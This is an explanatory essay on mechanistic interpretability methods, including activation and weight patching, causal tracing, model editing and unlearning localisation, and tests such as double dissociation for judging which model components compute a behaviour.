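Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is about Germany. A researcher copies the whole residual stream at the last position, after the final layer, from the clean run into the corrupted run. The model then gives "Paris" exactly the probability it had in the clean run, because the logits at that position depend only on that residual stream. The same would happen in any transformer, even one with random weights, on any task, so this perfect score is no evidence of where the model looked up the capital.

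Patching the last position at earlier layers is only slightly more informative. The patch has little effect in the first layers, because nothing about the country has reached that position yet, and its effect grows as the information arrives. But the model could have looked up "Paris" at the word "France" and passed on the answer, or it could have passed on "France" and looked up the capital afterwards. Patching would restore the answer in both cases.

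Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that patching an activation also replaces everything earlier components contributed to it, so a researcher can't tell whether a component extracts new information or passes on what it received.

### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

None of the scores so far has separated the toy network's selector from its relay, but looking at what each component receives does so immediately:

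| Digits | Selector receives | Selector gives | Relay receives | Relay gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The relay's output always equals its input, while the selector's output is the sum of its inputs modulo 4. A researcher can check this by setting a component's inputs by hand and recording that component's activation instead of the network's answer.

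Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between two standards for an explanation. One requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model. The other, called explanatory faithfulness, also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. Someone who thought the toy network's relay did the addition could predict every output correctly but would be wrong about what the relay receives.

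The comparison is harder in a real model. An attention head multiplies whatever it moves by matrices, so its output looks different from its input even if the head only copies. Measuring information doesn't solve this, because a component's inputs completely determine its output, so the output can't contain any information about the answer that the inputs lack. The selector's two digits together already contain all 2 bits of the answer, although neither digit contains any of it alone. If one digit is 3, for example, the sum modulo 4 is still equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

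The selector puts the answer in a form that later components can use directly. In a real model, one could therefore apply the same simple probe before and after a component to test whether the answer is easier to read afterward. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations, and took the layers where accuracy rose quickly to be the ones that look up the fact.

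The "before" measurement in this test has to cover everything the component reads. If an attention head copies the sport from another position where a probe could already read it, a probe at the new position will become more accurate even though the head only copied the information. As with any use of probes, the test also has to accompany an intervention.

### Moving weights instead of activations

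Another approach is to move a component's weights from one model to another. The weights contain only the results of training, whereas an activation also includes the results of earlier computation on the current prompt.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on invented facts, such as which real actors starred together in a made-up film. They ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights while it processed certain tokens. They then checked whether the right actor was among its five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them at all the other tokens recovered almost none.

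For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. A model can therefore add the new fact while reading the actor's name, or retrieve it just before answering. In the second case, the attention heads seemed to need training on sentences of the same form, while the MLP layers near the end of the model seemed to need training on the facts themselves. This is roughly what we would expect if the heads find and move the actor's name and the MLP layers supply the missing fact.

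Weight patching, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced in April 2026, applies the same idea to single heads and neurons. They studied how Llama models follow instructions such as writing a whole answer in capital letters. For each instruction, they found the direction in which it moves the residual stream of an instruction-tuned model. They then copied one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, kept the prompt the same, and computed

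score = [F(base with copied weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)],

where F is the similarity between the residual stream and that direction. A score of 1 means that one component's weights recover the whole difference between the models.

They also copied activations between the two models on the same prompt. On the capital-letters task, this gave the highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching gave them to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The important heads also attended unusually strongly to the instruction. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are the likely source of the signal and that the heads gather and route it.

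To check this, they traced which neurons supply input to the heads that scored highest under activation patching. In the 3-billion-parameter model, weight patching had also found an average of 35% of the neurons traced from each of the top 20 heads. The two methods therefore seem to identify connected parts of one process, although much of the heads' input comes from elsewhere.

The comparison may be somewhat biased against the heads. When Sun and colleagues copied a head's weights, they left out the matrices for its keys and values, because several heads can share them. These matrices help determine where a head attends and what it moves, so copying them too might have raised the heads' scores.

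Weight patching also has a more basic limitation. It finds where training made the difference between two models, which is the source of a behaviour only if the earlier model couldn't already compute the result. Suppose an early version of the toy network had a working selector and enabler but a broken relay, and further training repaired the relay. Copying the relay's weights into the early version would restore every answer, so the relay would get a perfect score even though it does no addition. Copying the selector's weights would restore no answers.

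### Do high scores show where to edit a model?

If a score identifies the component that stores a fact, one might expect that component to be the best place to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that it reproduced correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising that adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", and then restores the clean activations in a few neighbouring layers. In their example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of that drop that restoring the activations reverses. To edit facts, they mainly used ROME, which changes one MLP layer's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's inventors had used average causal tracing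 results to choose which layer to edit.

For individual facts, the tracing effect did little to predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was larger (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

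These figures may overstate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

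They conclude that tracing and editing show different things. Tracing finds where the model carries a fact as it runs, while a successful edit may override what other layers contribute. This makes sense if some layers are relays, because setting the relay in the toy network controls the answer just as well as setting the selector.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model computes something. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness. A standard steering method made the model more truthful when applied to those heads and usually did almost nothing at random ones, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads often worked just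 as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model.

The result shows that a powerful enough search can make many different parts of a model look responsible for a behaviour. It doesn't show that heads chosen by intervention would be no better than random, because the experiment covered only one model and one concept, and the heads were chosen by probing.

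Later work suggests that the kind of evidence used to locate a fact matters. Guo and colleagues compared edits to the layers that seem to look up facts with edits to components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching. They expected scores based only on the output to favour components that extract and format answers for many facts. If so, editing those components could leave the fact in the model, where it could still be retrieved in some other way.

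In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers held up better when Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Edits guided by output-based scores often did no better than edits to the whole model. The lookup layers were all MLP layers, but the researchers included random MLP layers as a control and reached the same conclusion.

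Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, which is a problem for all of these studies. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore built models in which they did know. They trained OLMo models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network. They then applied methods meant to make a model forget some of the people, and measured whether these methods mainly changed the weights assigned to those people.

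None of the existing methods did much better than chance. In the smaller model, the most precise of them had an AUC of 0.515 for email addresses, even though the model seemed to have lost nearly all the information it was meant to lose. A simple method that was given the right weights in advance reached 0.915. It also best resisted further training meant to restore the email addresses, though one existing method resisted equally well for phone and licence numbers.

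The experiment shows that knowing a location precisely can be useful. It is less informative about scores for components, because the right weights were scattered at random across layers, so no head, neuron or layer was the correct answer. Ordinary training, by contrast, might well concentrate a fact in a few components.

Two other recent papers also make it hard to draw a general conclusion. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) attributes the success of localisation in unlearning to most such work being about knowledge in MLP layers, and warns that locations go out of date as further training changes a model. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines causal tracing with weight transplants to decide which MLP layers to change so that a model forgets particular people. It treats being involved in producing an answer and storing editable knowledge as separate properties that need separate tests.

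### What an intervention can establish

An intervention shows what changed under the conditions tested. It does not show that a behaviour needs the components involved, or that no other components could produce it. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. That figure depends on reading ordinary verbs strictly, because they treated words like "encodes" as strong causal claims.

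Joshi and colleagues class claims about what would have happened in a particular case as the strongest, such as whether a model would still have refused a certain prompt without a certain head. They consider such claims very hard to verify. That seems too pessimistic for a single head, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only that head changed. Their doubt is much more reasonable for a claim about a concept such as honesty, because nobody knows which change to the activations would remove honesty and nothing else.

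A claim that a component does a particular job therefore needs several kinds of evidence. Five further tests can provide evidence that the component isn't just an enabler and that the result isn't an artefact or an accident of the test prompts. A component that only relays information could pass all five, so they don't replace comparing its inputs with its outputs.

### Selectivity and double dissociation

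Removing a component that does arithmetic should damage arithmetic much more than other tasks, while removing an enabler should damage them all. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes both "universal heads" and heads whose removal took away mainly one capability.

The result depends on which tasks a researcher compares. A component that handles numbers in general would look like an arithmetic component if the other tasks were translation and poetry. Arithmetic may also be more fragile than the other tasks, so general damage would show up there first.

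A double dissociation addresses this second problem. Suppose removing component A lowers accuracy on arithmetic from 90% to 50% and leaves translation at 90%. This could happen because both tasks use a shared resource and arithmetic is more fragile. In that case, no damage to the resource should harm translation while sparing arithmetic, so finding a component B whose removal does this rules out the explanation. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to compare patients with different brain injuries.

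Sun and colleagues ran a version of this test that restored neurons instead of removing them. For each of six instructions, they took the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most, restored them in the base model, and tested it on all six instructions. Each set usually helped most with its own instruction, though it often helped with others too.

Two relays on separate routes would also show a double dissociation, because removing each one would disrupt only the task that depends on its route. With thousands of components, a researcher could find a convincing pair by chance, so the pattern needs to hold on prompts that were not used to choose the components.

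### Graded response

If a component represents a quantity, setting it to a series of values should produce a corresponding series of outputs. This directly tests specificity, and such a result is evidence against the component being an enabler that is simply on or off.

A smooth response can still be misleading. Turning a component up might gradually make every answer more confident without favouring any particular one, as moderate changes to super weights seem to do. Joshi and colleagues add that a steering direction may change behaviour in proportion to its strength but still mix several concepts or work through a route the model doesn't normally use. The controls for artefacts described earlier are therefore just as necessary here.

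### Swapping content for a predicted wrong answer

In a more demanding test, researchers replace a component's content and predict which wrong answer the model will give. General damage can produce many wrong answers but should rarely produce the predicted one. Darade and Thorat's digit experiment is an unusually clean success, since swapping in a different D made the model give the other problem's answer almost every time.

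*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, October 2026) applied this test to four attention heads in GPT-2 small. These heads consistently attend from a verb to its subject, which might suggest that the model uses them to identify the subject. In a sentence beginning "The woman by the window is", the next word could be "amused", which suits the woman, or "dusty", which suits the window. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend from "is" only to "window". If the model relied on the heads to identify the subject, it should then have preferred "dusty".

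They measured the preference on a scale where 1 matches the model's behaviour on "The woman is" and 0 matches its behaviour on "The window is". The average across their sentences fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. They also compared the heads with 500 random sets of four other heads. When they resampled the sentences and the random sets, the random heads had the larger effect 12.3% of the time, too often to conclude that the syntax heads have an unusually large effect. On a second measure that covered every possible next word, the figure was 3.5%, just below their 5% threshold.

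The heads therefore have some influence, but they don't control how the model interprets the sentence. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the model may carry the same information, or that the heads may have mattered more early in training and be left over from then. In the second case, the heads would have a selected function but contribute little now. GPT-2's developers didn't release versions from earlier in training, so nobody can check the second explanation directly.

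A component that fails the test may still contribute, because backup components can hide its effect. Passing isn't conclusive either, because a search for a direction that produces the predicted answer can find an artefact. The study also used only 48 sentences, all of one type, and the researchers excluded two of them from the analysis of word pairs.

### New contexts

The last test repeats the intervention on different wording, formats and subjects. This helps rule out effects that depend on a coincidence in the original prompts, such as every prompt about France being in French. Joshi and colleagues cite edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question and steering vectors whose strength is wrong for new kinds of text. Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice questions are a good example of the test because they change the answer format while keeping the fact the same.

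Testing a component in new contexts can mislead in both directions. A very stable effect may come from a relay close to the output, like the nerve signal in the pigeon example. A component whose effect varies may still have a real but narrow function, like an induction head that does almost nothing until some text repeats. A researcher should therefore state in advance where the component should and shouldn't matter, and test both.
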